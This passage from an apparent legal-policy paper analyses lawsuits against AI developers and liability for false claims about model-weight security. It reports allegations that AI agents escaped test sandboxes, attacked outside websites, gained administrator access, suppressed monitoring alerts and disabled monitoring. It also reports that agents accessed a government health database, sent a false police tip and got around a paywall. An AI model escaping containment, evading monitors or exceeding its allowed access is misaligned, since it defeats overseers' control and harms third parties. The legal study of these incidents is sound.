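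Fifteen states jointly demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Bonta went further, announcing a formal investigation in September and serving a subpoena on September 30, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

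### The assurances California calls misleading

In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "repeatedly assured users and the public" that it had appropriate safeguards. The table pairs the main assurances, as paraphrased by the state, with the facts the state alleges. A sandbox is a test environment sealed off from other systems.

| Assurance | Facts alleged by the state |
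| --- | --- |
| OpenAI monitors its models robustly | For weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped; it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later |
| It tests models in sandboxes strong enough to hold them | Agents reached the internet and attacked outside systems; others gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI |
| It runs experiments under strict control and constant oversight | It broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its protections were too weak |

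The state also alleges that OpenAI omits or removes its released models' safeguards when it experiments. An ordinary reason for doing so is that testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to hack. But without those safeguards, the main protections are the sandbox and the monitoring, which OpenAI allegedly misdescribed.

One escape would not prove much, just as the theft at Heartland did not prove that its security statement was false. The alleged warning signs in the weeks before the attack and the number of incidents are better evidence for the state. Xinhua reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

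If OpenAI presented the 27 as a complete list, that was at best a half-truth. OpenAI may have an innocent explanation, for example that it compiled the two figures at different times or publicly used a narrower definition of losing control.

The case will depend heavily on OpenAI's exact words. "We test our models in sandboxes" was probably true in July, while "our sandboxes prevent models from reaching the internet" was not. The complaint's introduction mostly summarises the assurances instead of quoting them, so they may sound more definite than they were.

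Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's later publications. In October, the company disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Both support the claim that the monitoring had gaps. They don't show what OpenAI knew when it made its earlier statements, but California, like the FTC, does not have to prove that.

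The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). California mainly accuses OpenAI of handing over too little, which is very different from what Joseph Sullivan did at Uber, where he hid a theft from the FTC and approved false answers. A company may argue openly that a subpoena is too broad, and a judge can then order it to produce more.

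### An old consumer law instead of SB 53

The complaint's caption cites a section of the civil code on public nuisances and the Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53, although that law was ten months old and only Bonta's office can enforce it. Bonta could still rely on it indirectly, because violating another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

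SB 53 does not clearly cover the incident. It bans only false statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's own framework, and an attack that exposed five datasets was not a catastrophe under the Act. The state could argue that the models' hacking ability was itself a catastrophic risk, but it would have to win that argument before turning to whether OpenAI had misled anyone.

One allegation would suit SB 53 better. California alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If OpenAI uses that framework to comply with SB 53, breaking a promise in it would violate the Act even if OpenAI made no false statement. OpenAI would probably dispute what the promise means. It told Fortune in February that the wording of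 another part of the framework was ambiguous.

The older Unfair Competition Law is also easier for the state to use than SB 53, which excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. Under the older law, Bonta has to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, so an executive's sincere belief that the sandbox worked is no defence.

Developers' lawyers have focused on what goes into the SB 53 framework, but under California's theory, a blog post about testing could be just as risky. A win for the state would not settle what SB 53's own ban on misleading statements means.

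### The remedies and OpenAI's answer

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger they create. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Unlike the FTC in its Zoom case, California can fine OpenAI for a first offence.

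The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If a court imposed the maximum for each of 80 losses of control, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted every customer who read a misleading page, the total could reach billions of dollars. California courts have sometimes counted this way. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million for the deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

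The nuisance claim does not require a false statement. A public nuisance interferes with a right that a community shares, and the state argues that OpenAI's experiments threaten anyone with a computer connected to the internet. At a press conference, Attorney General Bonta compared AI models to cars and toys, saying "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), he argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.

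That is liability for dangerous conduct, which even an honest company could face, but a company's statements can still matter. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three paint companies, relying on the fact that they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company published since July and to its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

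The first part of that answer is a better defence against the nuisance claim than against the deception claim. If nobody knows how to contain such agents reliably, it may be unfair to blame one company for failing, though a court could equally conclude that nobody should run the tests. Other laboratories' difficulties do not affect whether OpenAI told the truth about its own, and they may even weaken its defence, because a company that knew the problem was unsolved had less reason to reassure people.

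Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court is known to have ruled on any of them by early December.

### Florida's suit against Sam Altman

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, seven weeks before the company announced the Hugging Face attack. The case is about ChatGPT, not network security, but it names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. James Uthmeier, the Florida Attorney General, called it the first suit by a state against the company. Boone reported that at least eight states had sued OpenAI by November over harm to children or dangerous advice to adults.

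According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), OpenAI markets ChatGPT as safe, trustworthy and reliable, including to parents, when it is none of these things. The state accuses the company of deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that ChatGPT has helped people plan mass shootings and encouraged others to kill themselves.

According to Action News Jax, OpenAI replied that in two shootings described in the complaint, its models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects to seek real-world support, and that it had cooperated with the police.

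Several statements Florida quotes are vague. OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission" is close to Marriott's claim that protecting customers' data was critical to it, which a court thought too modest to contradict. Altman's description of a ChatGPT model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" sounds like puffery. Florida's argument about omissions is stronger. It alleges that advertisements showed ChatGPT handling complex and even medical tasks without disclosing that it makes mistakes. OpenAI can respond that ChatGPT itself has long displayed a warning about mistakes. A court would then have to decide whether a reasonable consumer saw the warning in time.

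Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable because he allegedly took part in the deception and approved it. It says he directed OpenAI's safety policies and chose which features went into the product. The most specific allegation is that safety staff asked for more time to test the model GPT-4o after a one-week evaluation, and Altman "personally overruled them", according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

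In the Uber and SolarWinds cases, the government pursued the security chief and not the chief executive. Florida has instead pursued the chief executive, Altman, and alleges that he ignored warnings from the safety staff. If its account is true, this is fairer, because an executive who can overrule a safety team has more control than the team over whether the company's statements are true. But Altman's involvement is harder to prove than Timothy Brown's at SolarWinds, because Brown allegedly approved one specific page, while Altman runs a large company that publishes many statements.

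Florida has expressly disclaimed any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case from the circuit court in Highlands County to federal court. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* questions whether all of the state's theories will survive, because courts developed product liability for physical goods, and a chatbot's answers vary with every conversation. The deception claim avoids that problem, since consumer law has always covered services. As of November, press coverage had mentioned no ruling on either claim.

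### The suit against five developers

Public Citizen, a consumer group, and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco in November 2026. Like Bonta, they rely on the Unfair Competition Law, but concealment is not their main accusation. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* describes the July attack and similar incidents. It then cites the developers' own warnings that AI could cause catastrophes and says the companies "are not wrong" about that risk.

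The non-profits argue that the companies are building systems they don't understand and can't reliably control. Besides the Hugging Face attack, their examples include unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. Two other examples involve Anthropic's models, which allegedly sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach vote-count data from Georgia.

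The companies' candour about AI's risks works against them here, because the non-profits use it as evidence that the companies' leaders knew of the danger. They quote Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25 per cent chance that things will go very badly. A company that had never discussed these risks would have given them less to quote. In a deception case, the same candour would protect a company, because a reader who has been warned is hard to mislead.

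The suit faces two serious legal obstacles. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, and the non-profits were not hacked. They may still qualify, because in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the state's Supreme Court allowed an organisation to sue on the basis of staff time it had spent responding to an insurer's policy that threatened its mission. Time spent on the lawsuit itself does not count.

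The second obstacle is SB 53. The same court held in *Cel-Tech* (1999) that judges may not use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid something the legislature has permitted. The developers can argue that California considered how to regulate the training of frontier models and chose to require disclosure rather than stop the training. The non-profits can answer that *Cel-Tech* also distinguishes between permitting conduct and merely failing to ban it. The non-profits have the better reading of SB 53, which nowhere gives developers permission to run dangerous experiments. But a judge may still hesitate to halt an industry under a general law about business practices.

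The non-profits are asking for an injunction, not money. Their case was a few weeks old in early December and had produced no known ruling.

### The European Commission's inquiries

By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems.

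Poor security can itself violate the EU's AI Act, so the Commission does not need to find a false statement. Its main legal difficulty may be timing. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such tests beyond its reach, The Next Web reported in October. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the companies could say that an experimental model in a sandbox fits that description exactly. The Commission could reply that an attack on another company's servers is no longer just research, or that the models were versions of ones already on sale. If the lawyers are right, the exemption might also cover the months of training when a developer first has new weights to protect.

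### What a share offering changes

A company must file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1, before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic filed the second amendment to its registration statement on 10 November 2026. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if the statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue material fact or left out one that the rules required or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading.

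The investors who sued SolarWinds and Equifax had to plead scienter. Investors who sue under section 11 need not show that the company knew about the error or was careless. The Supreme Court described the company's liability in *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983) as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Congress chose this strict rule because a company selling its shares for the first time knows far more about itself than the buyers do, and it receives their money.

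The developer in the earlier example claims to encrypt every copy of its weights, but a research team keeps an unencrypted one on a server. Suppose the developer includes the claim in its registration statement and sells shares at $100. A year later a newspaper reveals the copy and the price falls to $70. An investor who bought in the offering and still holds the shares could claim $30 per share. The developer could reduce that sum by proving that something else, such as a bad week for technology shares, caused part of the fall. It would be no defense that the CISO had ordered a careful search and honestly believed the claim, though that would probably defeat a suit under Rule 10b-5.

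Directors, the banks that manage the sale and the executives who sign the document can also be liable, but they have a defence if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe it was accurate. The chief executive and the finance chief must sign, but the CISO normally does not and so is usually not liable under section 11. Those who can be liable therefore have a strong reason to question the CISO closely before the sale, as do the banks' lawyers. Few outsiders have both the access and the financial motive to check a private developer's claim about weight security in that way.

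Section 11 has limits that matter for claims about security. Investors have no damages if the share price never falls below what they paid, so a company owes nothing under Section 11 for a false claim that nobody discovers. Investors have at most three years after the offering to sue, and *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023) requires them to show that their shares came from the registered offering. Tracing shares this way becomes difficult once early employees and investors start selling unregistered shares on the same market.

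Puffery is no more actionable here than elsewhere, and sincere opinions have the protection that *Omnicare*, also a section 11 case, gave them. Predictions are riskier in an initial public offering than in a public company's later statements, because a 1995 law that shields many forward-looking statements from investors' suits does not cover those made in the offering. If a developer told investors in its offering that it would protect its next model to a certain standard, the law would not shield that statement.

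### Anthropic's filing

Two passages in Anthropic's amended S-1 show how a developer can write about danger under these rules. According to the non-profits' complaint, Anthropic warned in one that "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" may exceed what the insurance industry could cover. In the other, Anthropic said it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and that it based this judgement on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

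Neither passage claims that Anthropic is safe or secure. The first is a warning, which investors can attack only if it understates the risk or presents something that has already happened as a possibility. The second is an opinion that states its basis, which is close to what *Omnicare* recommends. A shareholder would struggle to argue that either passage hid the danger. A warning that spies might steal the model weights would be similarly hard to attack, unless Anthropic already knew of a theft when it sold the shares.

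The non-profits filed their suit in the same week as the amendment and quoted its insurance warning. The warning helps Anthropic defend itself against future shareholders, but within days it was also helping other plaintiffs. Anthropic's lawyers can't easily protect it against both groups, but they will probably give priority to the shareholders, whose claims could be worth billions of dollars and need no proof of fault. On balance, that favours frankness about risks in the registration statement.

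The disclosure rules for registration statements do not favour detail about protections. If Anthropic copied the list of weight-security controls from its August risk report into its S-1 registration statement, it would have to include any caveat that readers needed in order not to be misled. It could not black out the caveats, as it did in the report. Leaving the list out would be safer. SEC rules require an S-1 to discuss the main risks of an investment, but they do not require the detailed cybersecurity disclosures of Item 106 until a company files annual reports.

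Even if the S-1 omits the list, Anthropic's risk reports could still support a claim of securities fraud, because under the SolarWinds ruling such a claim can rest on a document written for readers other than investors. Anyone suing under Rule 10b-5 would again have to prove scienter.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta are already publicly traded, so that rule and the annual reporting duties apply to them now. Both are so large that a false claim about one model's weights might not affect their share price much, which would make materiality harder to prove than at a company whose business is almost entirely AI models. OpenAI would be in much the same position as Anthropic if it sold shares to the public. The Next Web described it in June as building enough revenue to justify an offering.

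## Would liability give a pre-training attestation force?

No court seems to have ruled on a false statement about how an AI developer protects its model weights, so an invented case has to serve as the test. Suppose a large frontier developer in California is about to start a training run. Its CISO signs a pre-training attestation with four sentences:

- a general assurance: "Our security is industry-leading."
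- a named control: "All access to weights requires hardware-based authentication." (Each user needs a physical key as well as a password.)
- a forecast: "These controls would stop a cybercrime syndicate."
- a framework claim: "We follow the security section of our published frontier AI framework."

The fifth part is an omission. A month earlier, the developer had paid outside testers to try to steal the weights of its current model. They succeeded through an old backup service that requires only a password, using methods any competent criminal gang would know. The CISO read their report but does not mention it. In its framework, the developer promises that before starting a new training run it will repair every serious flaw testers find, but it has not repaired this one.

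### The five parts and the legal routes

The table assumes that the developer publishes the attestation, also sends it to a federal agency, and sells something to the government.

| Part | Consumer law | Investors' fraud suits | False Claims Act | SB 53 | Crime of lying to a federal agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General assurance | Only as part of a wider impression | No | No | Unlikely | No |
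| Named control | Yes, if customers would care | Yes | Yes, if it matters to payment | Probably | Yes |
| Forecast | Yes, if it lacked a reasonable basis | Yes, if the signer disbelieved it or left out contrary facts | Possibly, if it helped win the contract | Possibly | Only if the signer disbelieved it |
| Framework claim | Yes, if customers would care | Yes, if the framework is specific | Only if the contract refers to the framework | Yes | Yes, if the framework is specific |
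| Silence about the test | Only if it makes another claim misleading | Only if it makes another claim misleading | Only if it makes a bill misleading or breaks a duty to disclose | Only if it makes another claim misleading | Only with a duty to disclose |

The general assurance is almost useless to a plaintiff. It is the kind of puffery that the judge in the SolarWinds case dismissed, although the FTC has challenged similar phrases when they appeared alongside specific claims. The assurance may also be true, because a developer can lead the industry in security even if every developer's weights are easy to steal.

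An investigator could disprove the claim about the named control in minutes by logging in to the backup service with a password. The testers' report would show that the CISO knew. Proving that the sentence mattered to its readers would be harder. Investors in a company built on its models would probably care. Rule 10b-5 also covers sales of private companies' shares, so a venture fund that read the attestation before investing could sue if the truth later cost it money. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters loses little when a thief copies the weights, but a hospital that paid for a custom model trained on patients' records has more at stake, because the thief might be able to extract some of those records.

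Under SB 53, California could argue that the developer misdescribed how it manages catastrophic risk when it named the control. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would not help a CISO who had read the report.

The forecast is an opinion, but under *Omnicare* investors could attack it because the CISO left out a recent test that suggested otherwise. The FTC could also invoke its policy, in place since 1984, that an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A forecast about a cybercrime syndicate is at least testable, since a company can hire people with similar skills. If the CISO had named the most capable states instead, experts would disagree about whether the forecast was true. A theft the following year would not prove that the CISO had disbelieved the forecast.

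SB 53 fits the framework claim best, because it expressly forbids false statements about following a framework. The developer might reply that the backup flaw was not "serious", which would be a weak argument after testers had copied the weights. But if the developer had promised only "appropriate" measures in its framework, its claim to follow the framework would be nearly as empty as the general assurance.

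The omission is a legal risk for the developer only because it could make the surrounding statements misleading. After *Macquarie*, investors have little basis to sue over a pure omission, so a cautious lawyer might tell the CISO to cut everything except "Our security is industry-leading". The CISO could then sign the attestation safely, but it would be useless to a reviewer.

### A confidential attestation

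A reviewer would probably have to promise confidentiality to get detailed answers. That would remove most of the people who could sue, because a statement cannot mislead investors or consumers who never see it. SB 53's bans would still apply, but California's attorney general would have to learn what the attestation contained before enforcing them.

The developer can lose this protection by telling customers that it "passed an independent security review". That claim is public even though the attestation is not, and the FTC could treat it much as it treated GoDaddy's claim to follow the Privacy Shield principles. The same claim in a document for investors could support a fraud suit.

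Requiring publication but exempting secrets may not produce much openness either. Oregon makes drug companies report price and cost information, and publishes most of it unless a company claims a trade secret. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), companies had reportedly claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023. The state had the power to publish trade secrets in the public interest but had never used it. An AI developer has a stronger case for secrecy than a drug company, because a description of its defences could help a thief.

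Under California's SB 53, the state's public records law does not cover developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that only staff with a specific need to know may see these summaries. A state could keep attestations confidential in the same way, but it would still need a law that punishes lies in confidential filings.

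### What a federal duty to attest would add

Federal criminal law has such a provision in Section 1001, which punishes anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The statement must be capable of influencing an official decision, but nobody has to believe it or lose money because of it. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison.

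Section 1001 would already apply if the developer volunteered the attestation to a federal agency reviewing its security. A law requiring attestations would ensure that the developer made one and would let the agency choose the questions. Government purchasing provides a precedent. In 2024 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a form on which software suppliers described their development practices. The supplier's chief executive or a delegate had to sign it below a warning about section 1001.

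A federal duty would also change how the law treats silence. Section 1001 covers people who conceal a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts generally require that the person had a legal duty to disclose it. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal official had left out relevant facts when he asked for ethics advice about a golf trip with a lobbyist. An appeals court overturned his concealment convictions because no clear rule had required him to say more. If Congress told developers to report every successful test theft in the past year, the invented CISO's silence could be a crime.

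Prosecutors would still have to prove wilfulness, which generally means that the signer knew the statement was false and knew that making it was unlawful. A CISO who carelessly forgot the backup service would not be guilty. A civil penalty for negligent errors could cover that case, as SB 53 partly does.

Requiring a signature under penalty of perjury would add less than one might expect. Federal law lets people sign such a declaration without a notary, and the maximum sentence is again five years. Perjury also doesn't cover answers that are true but misleading. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a businessman whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one, and left out his own. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because his answer was literally true and the lawyer could have asked a follow-up question. In *Thompson v. United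 States* (2025), the Court similarly held that a law against false statements to banks doesn't cover statements that are misleading but not false.

A CISO who wrote "our staff use hardware keys to access the weights" might rely on the same defence, since most of the staff do. The agency could prevent this by asking, "Can anyone read the weights without a hardware key?" A precise question would do more than an oath, although the word "perjury" might make some signers check more carefully.

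Whether obstruction law would apply to the review depends on the reviewer's powers. Section 1505, which prosecutors used against Joseph Sullivan of Uber, requires a pending agency proceeding. Courts have applied it to investigations by agencies that can take sworn testimony or issue orders. The review would probably qualify if the agency could demand documents and stop the training run, but probably not if an office merely filed the attestations it received.

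Timing could matter too, because if the attestation itself opens the review, the CISO may have signed it before any proceeding was pending. A false answer to the agency's follow-up questions would come during the proceeding, and the nexus rule would rarely help the developer then, because a lie about weight security naturally tends to affect a review of weight security. Section 1519 of the criminal code avoids the timing problem because it also covers matters that have not begun. Anyone who falsifies a document to influence a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction faces up to 20 years in prison.

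### When government contracts would bring in the False Claims Act

For the False Claims Act to apply, a developer's false statement about weights would have to affect a bill under a government contract. Having government customers is not enough. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The clearest case for liability would be a false statement under a contract that required hardware authentication for the weights. The government could also use the Act if the developer sent its attestation with a bid and officials relied on it in choosing the winner.

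Existing defence security rules may not apply to model weights. The score that LOGZONE allegedly misreported, and the affirmations that CMMC requires, cover systems that hold or protect defence information. A developer could keep that information on a well-protected network, store its commercial weights on another, and truthfully report a perfect score for the protected network.

Materiality would depend on what the government was buying. The National Law Review's *A Growing Trend* (2026) notes that courts have not settled when a cybersecurity requirement is central enough to a contract to be material, and that the answer will largely depend on the services and the kind of data involved. If an agency bought a chatbot to summarise public documents, the developer could argue that the theft of the weights would not affect the service. But if the agency had paid to train a model on sensitive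 records, the theft could expose those records.

Congress or a purchasing agency could remove much of this doubt by making the attestation a condition of selling frontier models to the government, and by refusing to pay developers that did not meet its terms. That would make triple damages and whistleblower suits available without a new enforcement law. It would not cover a developer that sold nothing to the government.

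### An illustration of deterrence

A company deciding whether to lie might multiply the chance that someone detects the lie by the chance that the government then proves it and by the penalty. The following illustration applies the actual legal rules to invented figures.

Repairing and retesting the backup service would delay the run by 30 days. The developer rents 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each, or $2.4 million a day, and can put half of them to other use while it waits, so the delay costs $36 million. The chance of detection is 20 per cent, and the chance of proof after detection is 50 per cent, so the developer has a 10 per cent chance of paying. An independent audit would raise the chances of detection and proof to 80 and 75 per cent, and the chance of paying to 60 per cent.

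The developer has also received $40 million under a federal contract that required hardware authentication. A court that treated the whole sum as the government's loss would award $120 million. Finally, federal law allows a criminal fine of up to twice the gain from an offence. If a jury accepted that the developer gained $36 million by avoiding the delay, the maximum would be $72 million.

| Sanction | Maximum | Expected cost without an audit (10%) | Expected cost with an audit (60%) |
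| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Criminal fine of twice the gain | $72 million | $7.2 million | $43.2 million |
| False Claims Act, triple damages | $120 million | $12 million | $72 million |
| Cost of telling the truth and delaying | $36 million | $36 million | $36 million |

Without an audit, lying is cheaper than delaying under all of these laws. With an audit, the two federal sanctions exceed the cost of delay, but SB 53's does not. Under SB 53, the developer would save money by lying even if it were certain to pay the penalty, and this would still have been true with the $10 million maximum in the earlier version of the bill. Even a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

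The result for the False Claims Act depends on how the court values the missing control. If the court valued it at a tenth of the contract price, triple damages would be only $12 million, and the developer would again save money by lying. The figures also leave out legal costs, lost customers and investors' suits, any of which could exceed the fine.

They also treat the company as a single person, but the CISO who signs does not receive the $36 million. A 10 per cent chance of a felony conviction could stop a CISO from signing even when a similar chance of a fine would not stop the company. Personal criminal liability may therefore deter lies that no plausible corporate penalty would.

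But if nobody requires the developer to mention hardware authentication, it can also leave the sentence out and avoid both the delay and the risk.

### The arguments for and against liability

Liability costs the public little because the government does not need inspectors in every data centre and spends money on a case only when it has evidence of a lie. The developer already has to know who can copy its weights, and writing that down costs little compared with a training run.

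Liability for misrepresentation also doesn't need a technical standard, so nobody has to settle what SL4 requires. A court only has to decide whether the backup service accepted a password. Developers could change their defences as attackers improve, provided they described the new ones truthfully.

The best evidence is inside the company. An engineer who maintains the backup service knows things that an annual inspection could easily miss. Some laws pay people to report what they know. Besides the rewards under the False Claims Act, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent when their information about a securities violation leads to penalties above $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward, so California's attorney general depends much more on employees coming forward without one, or on finding the evidence by chance.

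However, liability for false statements encourages developers to make vague ones. In the invented example, the developer's most useful sentence also carried the greatest legal risk. The developer could also truthfully disclose terrible security and start training the next day, because a law against lying does not require good security.

Most of the punishment would also come too late. A court might convict the CISO three years after thieves copied the weights, but the conviction would not recover the weights. The threat of punishment can still deter people from lying, but only if they expect someone to discover the lie. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights quietly, nobody may ever investigate.

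Finally, the burden tends to fall on CISOs, as it did at Uber and SolarWinds. Security officers have objected that such cases discourage candour, and that objection applies to pre-training attestations too.

Vague wording is the easiest problem to fix, because a regulator can write the questions. Changing who signs can reduce the unfairness to CISOs. Changing the penalties will not solve the timing problem. Someone has to check the attestation before training and have the power to delay the run if the answers are bad. Liability could make the developer's answers more reliable, but a reviewer would still have to decide whether to delay the run.

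### Limits on agency fines

If Congress created such a reviewer, it might want the agency to fine developers that lied. The Seventh Amendment, which guarantees jury trials in many civil cases, limits how the agency could impose those fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose penalties for securities fraud through its in-house judges. The Court reasoned that a penalty meant to punish is a traditional legal remedy and that securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud. A claim that a developer lied in an attestation would resemble common-law fraud just as closely.

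On 4 June 2026, in *FCC v. AT&T*, the Court upheld by eight votes to one a procedure that still lets an agency begin the process. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered four mobile carriers to pay penalties, from about $12 million for Sprint to $80 million for T-Mobile, over their handling of customers' location data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the FCC's orders are lawful because they do not bind anyone. A carrier can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department must then prove the whole case to a jury, which owes no deference to the FCC's findings. The unpaid penalty earns no interest, and the FCC cannot hold it against the carrier in other proceedings.

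An AI agency with the same powers could investigate the backup service, publish its findings and propose a penalty. A small developer might pay to end the matter, while a rich one could wait for a trial, which might never happen. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Justice Department might decline a case because of its own priorities or limited staff. Congress could avoid that by letting the agency's own lawyers take cases to court.

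These rulings are less of an obstacle to a decision about the run itself. Both concerned money penalties, and historically a judge did not need a jury to order someone to stop doing something. An agency that refused to approve a run until the developer repaired the backup service would probably not be imposing a penalty, though the developer could challenge its decision on other grounds. The Seventh Amendment also does not bind the states, and SB 53 already sends its penalty cases to court.

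### Free-speech challenges to a required attestation

The First Amendment does not protect fraud, so a ban on lying about weights is fairly safe. Requiring a developer to make the statement in the first place is more open to challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply to such requirements:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when the government dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
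- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising, is the most lenient. It allows requirements to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, if they are reasonable and not too burdensome.

A ruling of 9 November 2026 on California's climate disclosure laws suggests how a court might treat different parts of the invented attestation. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a split panel of the Ninth Circuit let the state keep requiring companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that requiring them to report other companies' emissions and assess future climate risks was probably unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures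 in Place* (2026) explains that the judges distinguished facts about past emissions from predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

The named control is like the emissions figures because it is a fact about the developer's own systems. The forecast is closer to the risk assessment, but predicting whether criminals can break into a backup service is much less political than predicting how climate laws will affect a business. A general question about whether a developer's models threaten humanity would be the hardest to defend.

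Because of the ruling, legislators who want both named controls and forecasts should put them in separate provisions and state that each remains in force if the other is struck down. The panel asked the trial court to decide whether the rest of the emissions law can stand without the part about other companies. If it cannot, the valid requirements could fall too, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). Legislators would also benefit from evidence that attestations improve security. The judges in the climate case credited studies finding that mandatory reporting cut companies' emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent, but there is no comparable research on statements about model weights.

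A confidential attestation may be easier to defend than a published one. In *Stolfi*, the case about Oregon's drug prices, the Ninth Circuit saw "several compelling reasons" not to presume that strict scrutiny applies when a company reports to the government. But the judges upheld the law as a regulation of commercial speech under intermediate scrutiny, so Oregon did not need the more lenient approach to win. They also acknowledged that in 2024 another panel had applied strict scrutiny to a confidential report. Online businesses had to give opinions about harm to children in that report, which makes it less like an answer to a question about passwords.

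The rule may soon change. On 22 June 2026 the Supreme Court asked for the federal government's views on whether to hear the drug companies' appeal, a step it takes in only about a dozen cases a term (Morgan, 2026, *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*). Elon Musk's AI company xAI had filed a brief in the case in March (Supreme Court docket, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, 2026).

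xAI has its own case against AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient *Zauderer* test. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undo similar laws across the country.

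Bernal's reasoning would apply less well to a pre-training attestation than to AB 2013. Customers cannot compare or buy a model that does not exist yet, so a developer could argue that its statement has no connection to a sale. A state could answer that the developer is training the model in order to sell it. The state's case would be stronger if it asked for facts in a confidential report instead of making the developer publish opinions.

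### Designing the attestation

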